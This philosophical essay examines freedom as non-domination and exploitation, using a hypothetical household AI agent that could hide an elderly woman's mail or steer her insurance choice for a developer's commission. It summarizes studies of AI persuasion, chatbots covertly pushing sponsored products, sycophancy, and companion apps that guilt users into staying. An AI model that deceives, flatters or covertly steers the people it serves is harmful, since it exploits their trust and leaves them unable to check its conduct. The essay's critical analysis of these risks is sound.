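# Non-domination and powerful artificial agents: whether a system that could exploit the people it serves leaves them free

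## Freedom as non-domination: the idea and its terms

In philosophy, republicanism is the theory that a person is free when no one else has unchecked power over the choices that matter in their life. Being subject to such power is domination, so republicans call this freedom non-domination. The theory can sound odd at first, because it implies that a person may be unfree even if nobody ever interferes with them, and that the law may constrain someone every day without making them unfree.

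The idea comes from the Roman republic. Romans called the relationship between a slave and a *dominus*, or master, *dominatio*, and a free person was someone who had no master. Machiavelli, the English republicans of the seventeenth century and many of the American founders later took up the idea. Its modern form owes most to the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit, whose 1997 book *Republicanism* set the terms of the current debate. Pettit told the magazine Persuasion that, in the Roman view, you had to be free of a boss to be free.

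### The kindly master

The standard argument for the theory is a story about a slave with a kindly master. The master has full legal power over the slave and could have him whipped at any time for no reason, but he lets the slave do as he likes. The question is whether the slave is free.

Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century philosopher who gave the rival theory its best-known statement, equated freedom with non-interference, so that people are free to the extent that others do not interfere with their choices. By this measure, a slave whose gentle master never interferes with him has a good deal of freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry points out that, on this view, he is also freer than the slave of a cruel master, and a slave who learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side becomes freer as his skill improves. Both men are better off than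 they might have been, but it is much harder to believe that a master's gentleness or a slave's tact has made either of them freer.

Republicans hold that a slave is always unfree, because he does as he wishes only for as long as his master lets him. Frederick Douglass, a former slave, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated", and republicans take this literally. The laws and customs that permit the master to treat the slave however he pleases make the slave unfree, and they remain in place whatever the master's mood on a given day.

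In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) tries to show that Berlin's own reasoning leads most of the way to this conclusion. Thomas Hobbes had held that an obstacle makes me unfree only if it blocks what I actually want to do. Berlin saw that on this view a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. He concluded that freedom requires every door to be open, including the doors I have no wish to walk through. Pettit then supposes that all the doors are open, but a doorkeeper can shut any of them at his own discretion. Anyone who walks through still depends on the doorkeeper's permission, so Pettit holds that freedom requires open doors and no doorkeeper. Berlin denied that people can become free by adjusting their wishes to an obstacle, and republicans likewise deny that they can become free by pleasing whoever controls the obstacle or by being lucky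 in who that is.

Pettit gives milder examples from modern life. In one, society gives a husband powers that his wife lacks. Even if he wishes he did not have them, she still depends on his continued goodwill. In another, from *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026), an employer could fire people for their political opinions but lets them say what they like at election time. Pettit writes that the staff have latitude, which is less than liberty. Critics object to counting unused power as a loss of freedom, and their objections need separate discussion, but the intuition behind the theory is clear enough to state the theory exactly.

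### The definition, part by part

In his 1997 book, Pettit defined domination as the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices open to another party, and one party dominates another to the extent that it has this capacity. Having the capacity is enough, even if its holder never exercises it. *Review of Philip Pettit's Republicanism* (2018) singles out this claim as the one that separates Pettit's view from Berlin's.

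Interference means knowingly making someone's choice worse, where a choice is a set of options that are up to the person choosing. Another agent can interfere by removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) entry illustrates the first three with a bicycle. If I destroy your bicycle, I remove the option of riding it. If I slash a tyre, I replace that option with riding after a repair. If you are easily intimidated and I tell you that only idiots ride bicycles, I misrepresent it. A penalty also replaces an option, because an option that now carries a fine is no longer the one you had. Offering a reward is not interference, because you can turn it down and still do the original thing, but a reward you could not refuse would be, even if you welcomed it.

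Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer count only the removal of an option as interference, while Philippe Van Parijs does not require the interferer to act knowingly. Pettit's definition is wider than Carter's, because it includes lies and penalties, but narrower than Van Parijs's, because it excludes accidents. It is also morally neutral, so a just law interferes with the people it restrains, and so does a friend who hides your car keys when you are drunk.

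The agent must be able to use the "capacity" in the definition more or less at will. Pettit adds that the agent must know about it, because someone who doesn't know he has the means to interfere cannot yet interfere in the relevant sense. The person under the power doesn't need to know about it. You can learn years later that somebody had you at their mercy, and conclude that you were less free at the time than you thought.

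Domination comes in degrees, and in the 2024 chapter Pettit lists several ways one case can be worse than another. The power may rest on a passing opportunity, like a mugger's in an empty street, or on a lasting advantage, like an employer's in a town with one factory. It may allow its holder to remove options or only to attach small penalties to them. The holder may find interference easy and safe or somewhat risky, and may find it more or less pleasant. So the question about any relationship is how far one party dominates the other, and in which choices.

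### What "arbitrary" came to mean

The last term, "arbitrary", has caused more confusion than the rest of the definition. It does not mean random, because a slave who can perfectly predict his master's actions is still a slave.

In 1997 Pettit called power over a person arbitrary if nothing forced its holder to track the interests that the person avowed or would readily avow. By 2012, in *On the People's Terms*, he held instead that power dominates people when they do not themselves control how its holder uses it. One reason for the change was that talk of interests invited a moral reading. If power stopped being arbitrary whenever someone put it to good use, "free" would start to mean "well treated", and a person with a kindly master would count as free. In his recent writing, Pettit therefore insists that he means an arbitrary power of interference, which is an unchecked power, and not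 a power of arbitrary interference, which sounds like a power to act badly.

Philosophers disagree about whether the new test changed Pettit's view or only its wording. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism, Pettit switched terms for clarity and his position stayed the same. The 1997 book supports this reading, since it already traced arbitrariness to a lack of controls and held that people's interests come to light only in public discussion where they can speak for themselves. But *What is arbitrary power?* (2017) treats the early and late tests as separate theories and raises objections to both.

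The 1997 and 2012 tests seem to give different results in some cases. Suppose that a trustee manages a competent adult's money, and that a strict court forces the trustee to spend it in her interests. She has no say in what the trustee or the court does. If the court judges her interests well, this arrangement comes close to meeting the 1997 test, but it plainly fails the 2012 test. The results differ less if the court goes by what she says she wants, because she then has some influence over the trustee. But they still differ unless she can ensure that the court and the trustee act on what she says.

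The philosopher Frank Lovett developed a third reading, on which power is arbitrary when no effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably constrain it. He described a society in which one group holds nearly all the power. The weaker groups cannot dislodge it, so they ask only that it write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them, and it agrees. On Lovett's account this reduces domination, though the weaker groups still have no say in the rules. At that stage of his work he accepted that even apartheid, had it kept strictly to explicit rules, might have ceased to be domination while remaining oppressive in other ways. Lovett is right that public rules and independent judges make a real difference to the weaker groups. But a theory on which apartheid could be free of domination loses much of what made the kindly master a compelling example. That is a strong reason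 to prefer the test of control, on which power is unchecked when its holder can interfere at will and the person subject to it does not control its use.

### Why law need not dominate

The test of control explains how republicans can view law favorably. States constantly interfere with people through prohibitions, taxes and inspections. If interference in itself made people less free, every law would take away some freedom, and a good law could at best prevent more interference than it imposes.

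Pettit begins his answer with an example in which Andrea gives Bob the key to the cupboard where she keeps her alcohol and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. That night she pleads, and Bob refuses, removing an option she badly wants at that moment. But because he is following her instructions and answers to her for how he does it, she controls his power over her, and he does not dominate her.

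Republicans say something similar about the state. In Pettit's account, public coercion does not dominate citizens insofar as they share equally in controlling those who wield it. A colony without that control is still dominated, even if its imperial government hardly ever interferes. Suppose the colonists rebel and set up their own government, which passes far more laws. By Berlin's measure they are less free, but most people would say they are freer. The English radical Joseph Priestley made the point about the American colonies in 1769, when he argued that the power that could compel the colonists to pay one penny could compel them to pay their last.

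This argument is weakest where it moves from Bob to the state. Andrea controls Bob single-handed, whereas a citizen of a large country has one vote among millions and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination points out, has no meaningful control over the state. Republicans can reply that no one could ask for more than a fair share of control. But fairness is a moral notion, and Pettit had hoped to define domination without one. The cupboard example shows that interference need not be domination when the person interfered with controls it. It is still disputed how small and indirect that control can be before the interference counts as domination.

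### Dominated choices and dominated persons

Not every choice deserves this much protection. If you can always take the last seat in a café before I get there, you may have some unchecked power over where I sit, but that doesn't make me your subject. Pettit therefore separates the domination of a choice, which may always be somewhat bad, from the domination of a person, which is clearly objectionable. You dominate me as a person when your unchecked power extends to my basic liberties.

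The basic liberties are the choices that a society treats as important for living well there. Pettit's examples include managing your own affairs, associating with others, moving house, getting access to material resources and entering contracts. Everyone must be able to exercise a basic liberty at the same time. Driving on whichever side of the road you please fails that condition, so the law instead gives people the liberty to travel under the rules of the road. A basic liberty must also remain worthwhile when many people exercise it. If everyone may address a meeting whenever they like, nobody gets much out of speaking, so meetings have rules of order. The list changes with culture and technology, and what a citizen of ancient Rome needed to live as a free person is a poor guide to what a citizen needs now.

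Republicans want these liberties to be equally secure for everyone. Pettit quotes Cicero's remark that liberty which is not equal throughout is not liberty. Equal security does not require equal wealth. Two people may both be free to travel even if only one of them owns a plane. It also does not require policing every choice, because social norms and the fear of disgrace restrain many powerful people well enough. People need enough security to look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference, a standard Pettit calls the eyeball test. This is why he treats being a free person as a status, like citizenship. If freedom were measured by counting undominated choices, hardly any two people would be equally free.

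### The household agent

Suppose a seventy-year-old woman who lives alone has an artificial agent run her household. An artificial agent is a machine system that pursues goals across varied circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. This one pays her bills, books her doctor's appointments and sorts her mail, which nobody else reads. She gave it these tasks herself and is relieved to be rid of them.

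Her home insurance comes up for renewal, and a cheaper insurer writes to her with an offer. The agent could hide the letter until the offer lapses. Pettit counts this kind of control over the agenda as removing an option, though it could also be called misrepresentation, since it misleads her about what is available. It is interference either way. The agent could instead show her the offer but add a fee for switching, which would replace the option with a worse one. Or it could tell her falsely that the insurer is unreliable and slow to pay claims. It could interfere with her choice of doctor in the same ways.

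We can assume that it never does any of these things. It passes on every letter, charges nothing extra and tells her the truth.

Pettit's list of basic liberties includes managing your own affairs and entering contracts, so unchecked power over the woman's mail and money would be power over her as a person. An assistant that only picked her music would not have that kind of power. Her position resembles the slave's in one respect, because she chooses her insurer freely only as long as the agent keeps showing her the offers. Otherwise it looks nothing like slavery, since no law makes her the agent's property and she took the agent on voluntarily.

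The woman is like Andrea, and the agent like Bob, in that she gave the instructions and the agent carries them out. But Andrea knows whether Bob has kept the key from her, whereas this woman would never learn that the agent had hidden a letter, so she may only trust the agent rather than control it. If so, republicans seem committed to saying that a perfectly honest assistant has made her less free, and it is unclear whether that counts against the assistant or the theory. It is also unclear who the master would be. The agent may not be able to have a will of its own to impose, and the company that built it may have more power over her insurance than the agent does. The kindly master's good character did not help his slave, but a master can change his mind, and perhaps engineers could build an agent that never would.

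## How exploitation differs from domination

The woman with the household agent could have two different complaints. One is that the agent can hide an insurer's letter at any time without her finding out. The other is that it did hide one, and its developer earned a commission when she renewed with the more expensive insurer. The first complaint is about domination, which means being at someone's mercy, and republicans think this wrongs her even if every letter arrives. The second is about exploitation, which occurs only if someone actually takes unfair advantage of her and someone gains by it.

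Writers on AI sometimes treat exploitation and domination as a single complaint. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that advertising and social media algorithms already dominate their users, partly because they shape people's behavior to benefit the companies that make them, and partly because users have almost no way to hold those companies to account. Only the lack of accountability bears on domination. A company could be fully accountable to its users and still overcharge them, or be accountable to nobody and treat them well. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, list exploitation and domination separately among several ways an AI system can fail the people it is supposed to help.

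### What makes an advantage unfair

A chess player who exploits a weak defence does nothing wrong, so philosophers need a narrower sense of the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Exploitation* (2001) reports broad agreement that exploiters take unfair advantage of someone and benefit at that person's expense. Philosophers disagree mostly about what "unfair" means.

Alan Wertheimer, whose 1996 book shaped much of the recent debate, concentrated on deals that leave both sides better off. Suppose a hiker is lost in the desert and a passer-by sells her a bottle of water for $1,000. She gains from the sale, because she would much rather pay than die, but the seller still seems to exploit her. Wertheimer explains this by comparing her position with two baselines. She is better off than if there had been no sale, but worse off than if the sale had been fair.

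Wertheimer proposed that a fair price is what the goods would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market, in which neither side is short of information or under undue pressure. At that price, he argued, neither side takes special advantage of the other's poor judgment or desperate situation. An equal split of the gains would be the wrong test of fairness. If the hiker values her life at a million dollars, she receives about 99.9% of the total gain from the sale, and by that test she is exploiting the man with the water.

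His test needs refining, because plenty of ordinary trade depends on one side knowing more or needing more than the other. Universities charge students for knowledge that the students lack. Someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich than she otherwise would, and the shop doesn't wrong her by selling her one. The household agent raises the same difficulty, since the woman uses it partly because it knows more about insurance than she does. The gap in knowledge can't be unfair in itself, but it becomes unfair when someone uses it to make her pay more than she would have agreed to if she had known what the agent knew.

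Suppose the agent moves her to an insurer that saves her $400 a year instead of one that would have saved her $500, because only the first pays the agent's developer a commission. On Wertheimer's account, the developer can still be exploiting her even though she is better off than she was without the agent, because fair advice would have saved her another $100 a year.

Some philosophers doubt that a deal like the hiker's can be wrong. If the seller was free to stay at home and leave her with nothing, and both of them agree to the sale and gain from it, it is hard to see how selling could be worse than staying at home. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that many standard cases of exploitation are not wrong, because the weaker party's consent is valid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people who write about exploitation are skeptical of the general claim that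 such deals cannot be wrong. Even if that claim is true, it does little to excuse the developer who takes a secret commission. The woman agreed to have an agent sort her mail, but nobody asked her to agree to an agent that sorts it in somebody else's favor. The puzzle is harder when the developer states its terms openly and she accepts them because she has no energy to look for better ones.

Robert Goodin bases his account of exploitation on a duty to protect the vulnerable. He defines exploitation as "playing for advantage in situations where it is inappropriate to do so", and he considers it inappropriate when it violates that duty. The duty applies regardless of how the person became vulnerable. An employer who presses an advantage over a desperate worker exploits her whether an old injustice or an ordinary recession made her desperate.

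This view fits the household agent in two ways. It doesn't require a market price, so it can cover wrongs in which nobody sells anything, such as working on a lonely person's feelings to keep her talking. It also answers the reply that the woman brought her dependence on herself by handing over her mail. One objection to any such view is that people will take foolish risks if they know that others must go easy on them afterwards. But someone who hands routine chores to a product sold for that purpose is hardly taking a foolish risk that the company must bear.

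Nicholas Vrousalis, unlike Wertheimer and Goodin, includes domination in his definition of exploitation. For him, A dominates B when A gets B to treat A's power over her as a reason to do what A wants, and A exploits B when A does this to enrich himself. On this view, exploitation is the profit people make from domination, and it need not be unfair. Richard Arneson objected that this definition covers too much. A hungry customer is vulnerable to a sandwich seller, who profits from her hunger, but unless the price is unfair, it is hard to see what the seller has done wrong. The objection is persuasive and suggests that any definition of exploitation needs to include unfairness.

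### An exploiter with nothing to gain

An artificial agent may have no interests of its own, and then it cannot profit from hiding a letter. Exploitation is still possible, because someone else can gain. Hospitals or patients, for example, may gain when medical interns are overworked, no matter who draws up the schedule. On Wertheimer's and Goodin's accounts, the household agent is like a salesman on a fixed salary who overcharges customers for his firm. The firm exploits the customers through him. If the agent loses letters through a software fault and nobody gains, the woman has had bad service, but nobody has exploited her.

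Vrousalis's account fits less well. Since the agent can't enrich itself, the exploiter has to be the developer, and the developer has to get the woman to act because of its power over her. But when the agent hides a letter, she renews because she believes she has the best price. Taken literally, the definition covers a developer that threatens to cut off her service unless she pays more, but not one that quietly steers her. Vrousalis could reply that the woman follows the agent's advice because it knows more than she does, and that its knowledge is a kind of power. But patients follow their doctors' advice for the same reason, so the reply would make every paid doctor a possible exploiter.

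Benjamin Ferguson holds that A exploits B only if A gains unfairly and also believes, or ought to have believed, that the gain wrongs B. He thinks that slightly unfair transactions are everywhere and that usually neither side can tell who is getting too much. If unfairness were enough, nearly all trade would be exploitation, and often nobody would be to blame. It is uncertain whether an artificial agent has beliefs of this sort, but its developer can meet the condition through negligence. If a company sees its commissions rise whenever its agent fails to mention rival offers, and does not look into why, it ought to have believed that something was wrong.

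### The two wrongs together and apart

Exploitation and domination often occur together because power over someone makes it easier to profit from them. The table gives an example of each combination, using "domination" in Pettit's sense of unchecked power to interfere.

| | Between people | With the household agent |
|---|---|---|
| Domination and exploitation | A landlord who can evict a tenant at will makes her pay twice the going rent. | Nobody checks what the agent does with the mail. It hides a cheaper offer, and its developer collects a commission on the renewal. |
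| Domination alone | A kindly master has full power over a slave and takes nothing from him. | Nobody checks what the agent does with the mail, but it passes on every letter and its developer charges a fair fee. |
| Exploitation alone | A stranger buys a stranded traveler's $1,000 phone for $150. | The woman sees all her mail and can block anything the agent does with it. While she is ill, the agent offers to appeal a rejected claim, which is not part of its job, at five times what others charge. |
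| Neither | A café sells a hungry customer a sandwich at the usual price. | The woman has the same control, and the agent offers to handle the appeal at the usual price. |

Exploitation without domination is the disputed combination, because Vrousalis's definition rules it out. In the phone case, adapted from an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thieves have emptied a traveler's hotel room and left her with only her phone. Given time she might sell it for $1,000, but she needs money now and would take as little as $100. The only buyer she can find would pay up to $200, and they settle on $150. The buyer takes unfair advantage of her bad luck, even though each of them gains $50 by their own reckoning. The split looks even only because the burglary has lowered the price she will accept.

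The buyer does not dominate the traveler in Pettit's sense, because he has no power to make her choice worse. If he walks away, she still has everything she had before she met him. The same is true of the sick woman, who can turn down the offer of an appeal and keep her control over the mail. Vrousalis could answer that the buyer does have power over the traveler, since he holds the cash she needs and she gives in to that. But if holding what another person needs is enough for domination, the café dominates its customers too, and Arneson's objection returns. It is better to say that Vrousalis uses the word differently. For him, domination happens when someone acts on another's power, whereas Pettit's master dominates his slave even while asleep.

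Exploitation and domination can overlap. Pettit counts an offer that nobody could refuse as interference, so the man with the water may well dominate the hiker, as well as exploit her, for as long as they are alone in the desert. The stranded traveler's situation could become more like the hiker's if her need became desperate enough.

The distinction matters because exploitation and domination need different remedies. A ban on commissions would stop the developer from profiting when the agent hides a letter, but the agent could still hide one. Giving the woman control over her mail would end that power, but it would not prevent an outrageous price for the appeal.

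### How well AI systems can persuade

Evidence that AI systems can change people's minds shows how large that capacity is, but it does not by itself show that anyone has used it to exploit people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this kind from four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

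Coaching the debaters with the AI system that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap closed when the AI systems had to write messages of human length at human speed, and they then did no better than the coached debaters. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of true claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether the listener thought the speaker had lied.

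In the last experiment, an AI system and professional canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7. Five to ten months after the policy experiments, the AI systems' effect on participants had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision about donating. This fading is reassuring about politics but less so about insurance, because an agent that advises someone on the day she renews her insurance only needs its influence to last until she has renewed.

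None of this amounts to exploitation, since the researchers told the systems to persuade, and raising a few pence for a children's charity took unfair advantage of nobody. It is not domination either, because the participants were volunteers who could end the conversation after two exchanges, and arguing with true claims is not interference. But false claims can interfere with people by misrepresenting their options, and these participants mostly failed to spot the false claims.

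### Steering, flattery and goodbyes

Shopping is closer to the household agent's work. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American readers choose an e-book from a catalog of more than 5,000, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as "sponsored". With a search page that listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one, about the rate expected by chance. The share was only slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that merely showed them first. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to push the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one.

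Warning people beforehand and labeling each promoted book "Sponsored" made no statistically significant difference, and 55.5% still chose one. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing, 40.7% chose a sponsored book and only about 15% reported noticing any bias. The chatbots rarely made things up. The tactics most closely linked to success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly, which is hard to police because a dull description of a good book can be entirely true.

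These readers may not have lost anything. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average no worse than the others. People who had met a pushy chatbot were about as likely as other participants to keep their book when offered a dollar instead, and most stood by that choice after the researchers told them what had happened. No one profited, because there was no real sponsor. Salvi and colleagues showed that a company could redirect a large share of its customers' choices with an instruction that few customers would notice. Whether doing so would exploit them depends on what the company sold them and at what price.

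Users may have some defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short instruction added by the user removed the bias toward sponsored products in all twelve models tested, though harmful sponsored products were an exception. But a user has to suspect bias before she thinks to add the instruction, and someone who has delegated her insurance to avoid thinking about it probably won't suspect it.

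Evidence about commercial chatbots is thinner. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,536 responses to shopping questions from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI summaries in Google Search. When ChatGPT recommended products, it stated a preference in the first person 79% of the time, against 7% for Gemini and 2% for the search summaries. The products it recommended often changed when the researchers repeated the question. Advice phrased as a personal preference may well carry extra weight, but these figures are not evidence that anyone paid for the recommendations, and recommendations this unstable are a poor sign of payment.

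Flattery can benefit a company even without a sponsor. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with users or praises them more than it should. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people became less willing to repair a conflict after discussing it with a sycophantic model. The model's replies also mentioned the other person less often than a non-sycophantic model's did. Yet participants trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its answers more highly and said they were more likely to use it again. Flattery can therefore harm users' relationships while helping the company keep them as customers. Under Ferguson's condition, this need not be exploitation if the company neither knows nor should know about it, but that exception doesn't cover a company that reads such findings and keeps the flattery to retain customers.

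The clearest evidence of exploitation comes from companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, the language model GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers classed a reply as manipulative if, for instance, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at a secret or ignored the goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none.

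To test whether such replies work on real people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. When the companion replied with a plain farewell, people stayed an average of 16 seconds. When it said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept writing, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

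This fits Goodin's definition closely. The apps earn more from advertising, subscriptions or purchases when people stay longer, and the replies use people's politeness and curiosity to keep them there after they have decided to go. People in the experiment lost only a minute or so, but lonely people who use these apps every day could lose much more. It is also uncertain how far the companies intended this. Users create many of the characters on Character.ai, for example, so the company may not have written the lines that make people feel guilty. It could still be negligent if it profits from those lines and leaves them in place.

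Domination depends on what an app's owner could do, so counting the app's manipulative replies can't establish whether its users are dominated. Flourish has a clean record, but its users may still be dominated, like a slave whose master happens to be kind, if the company could introduce guilt-inducing replies in its next update and nobody could stop it. PolyBuzz has a high score, but it has little power over someone who can delete it and lose nothing important, however badly it behaves when she says goodbye. To look for domination, researchers would have to find out who can change the app's behavior, whether users would know, and what they would lose by leaving.

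## Whether power that is never used makes people unfree

Republican theorists hold that the household agent's owner is unfree if nothing checks its power over her mail, even if it passes on every letter for the rest of her life. This is the most disputed claim in their theory. Philosophers have debated it mostly through human examples, where it is easier to judge because nobody doubts that a slave owner has a will of his own or that his slave has a great deal to lose.

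### The argument for the claim

The argument has three premises:

1. If you can do something only as long as another agent is willing to let you, you are not free to do it.
2. If another agent has unchecked power to interfere in a choice of yours, you can choose as you like only as long as that agent is willing to let you.
3. An agent can have unchecked power and never use it.

It follows that an agent can make people unfree without ever interfering with them. The second premise more or less follows from the meaning of "unchecked", and the example of the kindly master is enough to establish the third. Critics have therefore either denied the first premise or argued that something must be wrong with the premises because together they imply that nearly everybody is unfree.

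Republicans support the first premise in several ways. Freedom that depends on favor is insecure, since a slave can't plan beyond his master's good mood, or beyond his master's death if the heir is harsher. Dependence also changes how people behave. An employee who has watched her boss fire other people may keep her opinions to herself even though he has never threatened her, and her silence is then part of the reason he hasn't mistreated her. Finally, Pettit extends Berlin's point about the prisoner, remarking that nobody becomes free by "cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet" (quoted in Simpson 2017, *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*).

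The first two arguments fail if the master is completely reliable. A slave who knows for certain that his master will never interfere can make plans, and, as Simpson points out, he has no reason to be obsequious. The point about flattery still applies indirectly, because if a slave can't free himself by making his master kind, it is hard to see how having a master who was already kind could make him free.

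### Improbable interference

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer deny the first premise. They hold that only actual or probable interference takes away freedom, and that this is enough to explain what is wrong with having a kindly master. As Boccacci (2023) explains in *Domination and Freedom*, on their view a person's overall freedom depends on which actions she can perform in combination, with future actions weighted by the probability that nobody will prevent them. Combinations matter because, for example, a highwayman who demands your money or your life leaves you free to keep either one, but not both.

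By this measure, a kindly master reduces his slave's freedom in two ways. He adds some probability of future interference, which may be small but is rarely zero. He also removes some combinations of options. If an insult would enrage him, the slave can still insult him, but not without being whipped. Carter and Kramer can explain the silent employee in the same way, because she can't both speak out and keep her job.

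Carter and Kramer accept that an interference nobody expects hardly reduces freedom. An example by Boudewijn de Bruin, which Boccacci quotes, shows where they disagree with republicans. Sue can reach her apartment only by elevator. In one version of the story, Tania stands in front of the button and steps aside whenever Sue approaches. Tania is strong enough to stop her, and no law would punish her for it because the country is in a state of anarchy, but she never does. In the other version, Tania doesn't exist. Carter and Kramer have to say that Sue is equally free in both, while republicans say that she is freer without Tania. Many people will side with the republicans, but the example is hard to judge because it is hard to imagine someone standing in front of that button and really believe there is no chance that she will stay put.

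Michael Harbour's example of a slave with few skills and a rich, undemanding owner is more awkward for Carter and Kramer. The owner gives her plenty to use as she likes and hardly ever asks for her services. If he freed her, she would be destitute and face constant interference, so by Carter and Kramer's measure she has more freedom as a slave. Boccacci, who defends their general approach, admits that they must accept this. They can say that slavery wrongs her in some other way, but a theory of freedom ought to provide some grounds for objecting to slavery.

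Republicans do not ignore probability, although critics often say that they do. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, want protections that make interference as improbable as possible in any situation where a powerful agent wants to interfere, however improbable that situation may be. It helps to split the probability in two:

chance of interference = chance that the agent comes to want it × chance that it succeeds if it does

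Suppose there is a 1% chance that a kindly master will turn cruel this year, and that nothing would stop him if he did. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that a resentful neighbor will want to hurt you, but the law and a good lock give him only a 2% chance of succeeding. The chance of interference is 1% in both cases, so Carter and Kramer have no reason to distinguish them on this score. Republicans look at the chance that each man would succeed if he wanted to interfere, which is 100% for the master and 2% for the neighbor, and say that only the master dominates.

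### Ten interferences or fifty

A larger example puts the two theories in conflict. Agent A has unchecked power over 10,000 choices that the people of a town make each year, and it interferes in each with probability 0.001. In another town, Office B has power over the same number of choices and interferes 50 times a year. But B has to follow published rules, and anyone it restrains can challenge the decision before a tribunal that can reverse it. In this example, all the interferences are equally serious, and the tribunal gives people effective control over the office.

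| | Agent A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Choices within its power | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected interferences a year | 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 | 50 |
| Choices it can be expected to leave alone | 9,990 | 9,950 |
| Choices people make only by its leave | 10,000 | 0 |

A's town is freer if freedom is non-interference, because A is expected to leave 40 more choices alone, but B's town is freer if freedom is non-domination, because people in A's town make all 10,000 choices only because A allows it. The rankings differ because the probability that A interferes affects only the first. If that probability rose above 0.005, A would interfere more than 50 times a year on average, and B's town would be freer on both theories. If it fell to zero, A's town would be freer by a wider margin on the non-interference theory, but B's would still be freer on the non-domination theory.

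At 0.001, A is not quite a kindly master. If its interferences are independent, the probability of a year without one is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. So A will almost certainly interfere with somebody that year, and that person will have nowhere to appeal.

Carter and Kramer's measure of freedom takes in more than the number of interferences, so it could rank A's town lower. Suppose A rarely interferes partly because people take care not to annoy it. Say 1,000 of the choices include an option that would annoy A, everyone avoids those options, and anyone who took one would face a 0.2 probability of interference. If people stopped avoiding them, A would interfere about 209 times a year, 200 times in those choices and 9 in the rest. Carter and Kramer could then agree that B's town is freer. The disagreement is clear-cut only when A's restraint doesn't depend on how people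 behave.

The republican ranking leaves it unclear how to describe the 50 people whom Office B restrains. Dowding (2011), in *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem*, describes republican freedom as trivalent, because someone may be free, unfree or "non-free" to do a thing. The third category would suit these 50 people, but calling them non-free rather than unfree stretches ordinary usage. In his 1997 book, Pettit said that even a prison term need not take away someone's freedom. Boccacci replies that a prisoner has obviously lost a great deal of freedom, though he may keep the status of a free citizen. This seems right. Republicans would do better to admit that B's interference takes away some of people's freedom, and to rest their case on the fact that everyone in A's town has a complaint, including the people A never interferes with.

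### Giants, carers and a selective bully

Kramer also argues that the republican claim implies that people are unfree when they are not. He imagines a giant, born in an ordinary village, who is clever and strong enough to subjugate everyone else there. She loathes the idea of interfering with them, so she moves to distant hills where she will never meet them. Kramer accepts that she dominates the villagers but thinks it absurd to say that she makes them unfree.

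The example is difficult partly because it doesn't specify whether the giant's loathing makes her unable to interfere or only unwilling. Pettit allows that an inner obstacle can remove domination if it disables the agent, as a phobia might. If the giant cannot bring herself to hurt anyone, she can't interfere at will, and republicans can agree with Kramer that the villagers are free. If she merely prefers to stay away, a bad winter in the hills might change her mind, and the claim that the villagers live as they do with her permission is no longer absurd. Simpson adds that one giant would not make republican freedom impossible in general. There may be no giants, or the villagers may be able to restrain one, as the Lilliputians restrained Gulliver.

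According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marilyn Friedman points out that a carer who would never hurt a patient is still able to infect a wound instead of cleaning it, or to throw the patient down the stairs. Similarly, a persuasive person could talk gullible people out of their savings. If being able to do such things is enough for domination, nearly everyone who looks after another person dominates them, and the state would seem to have a reason to restrain strong or persuasive people. Friedman therefore counts only actual or attempted arbitrary interference as domination.

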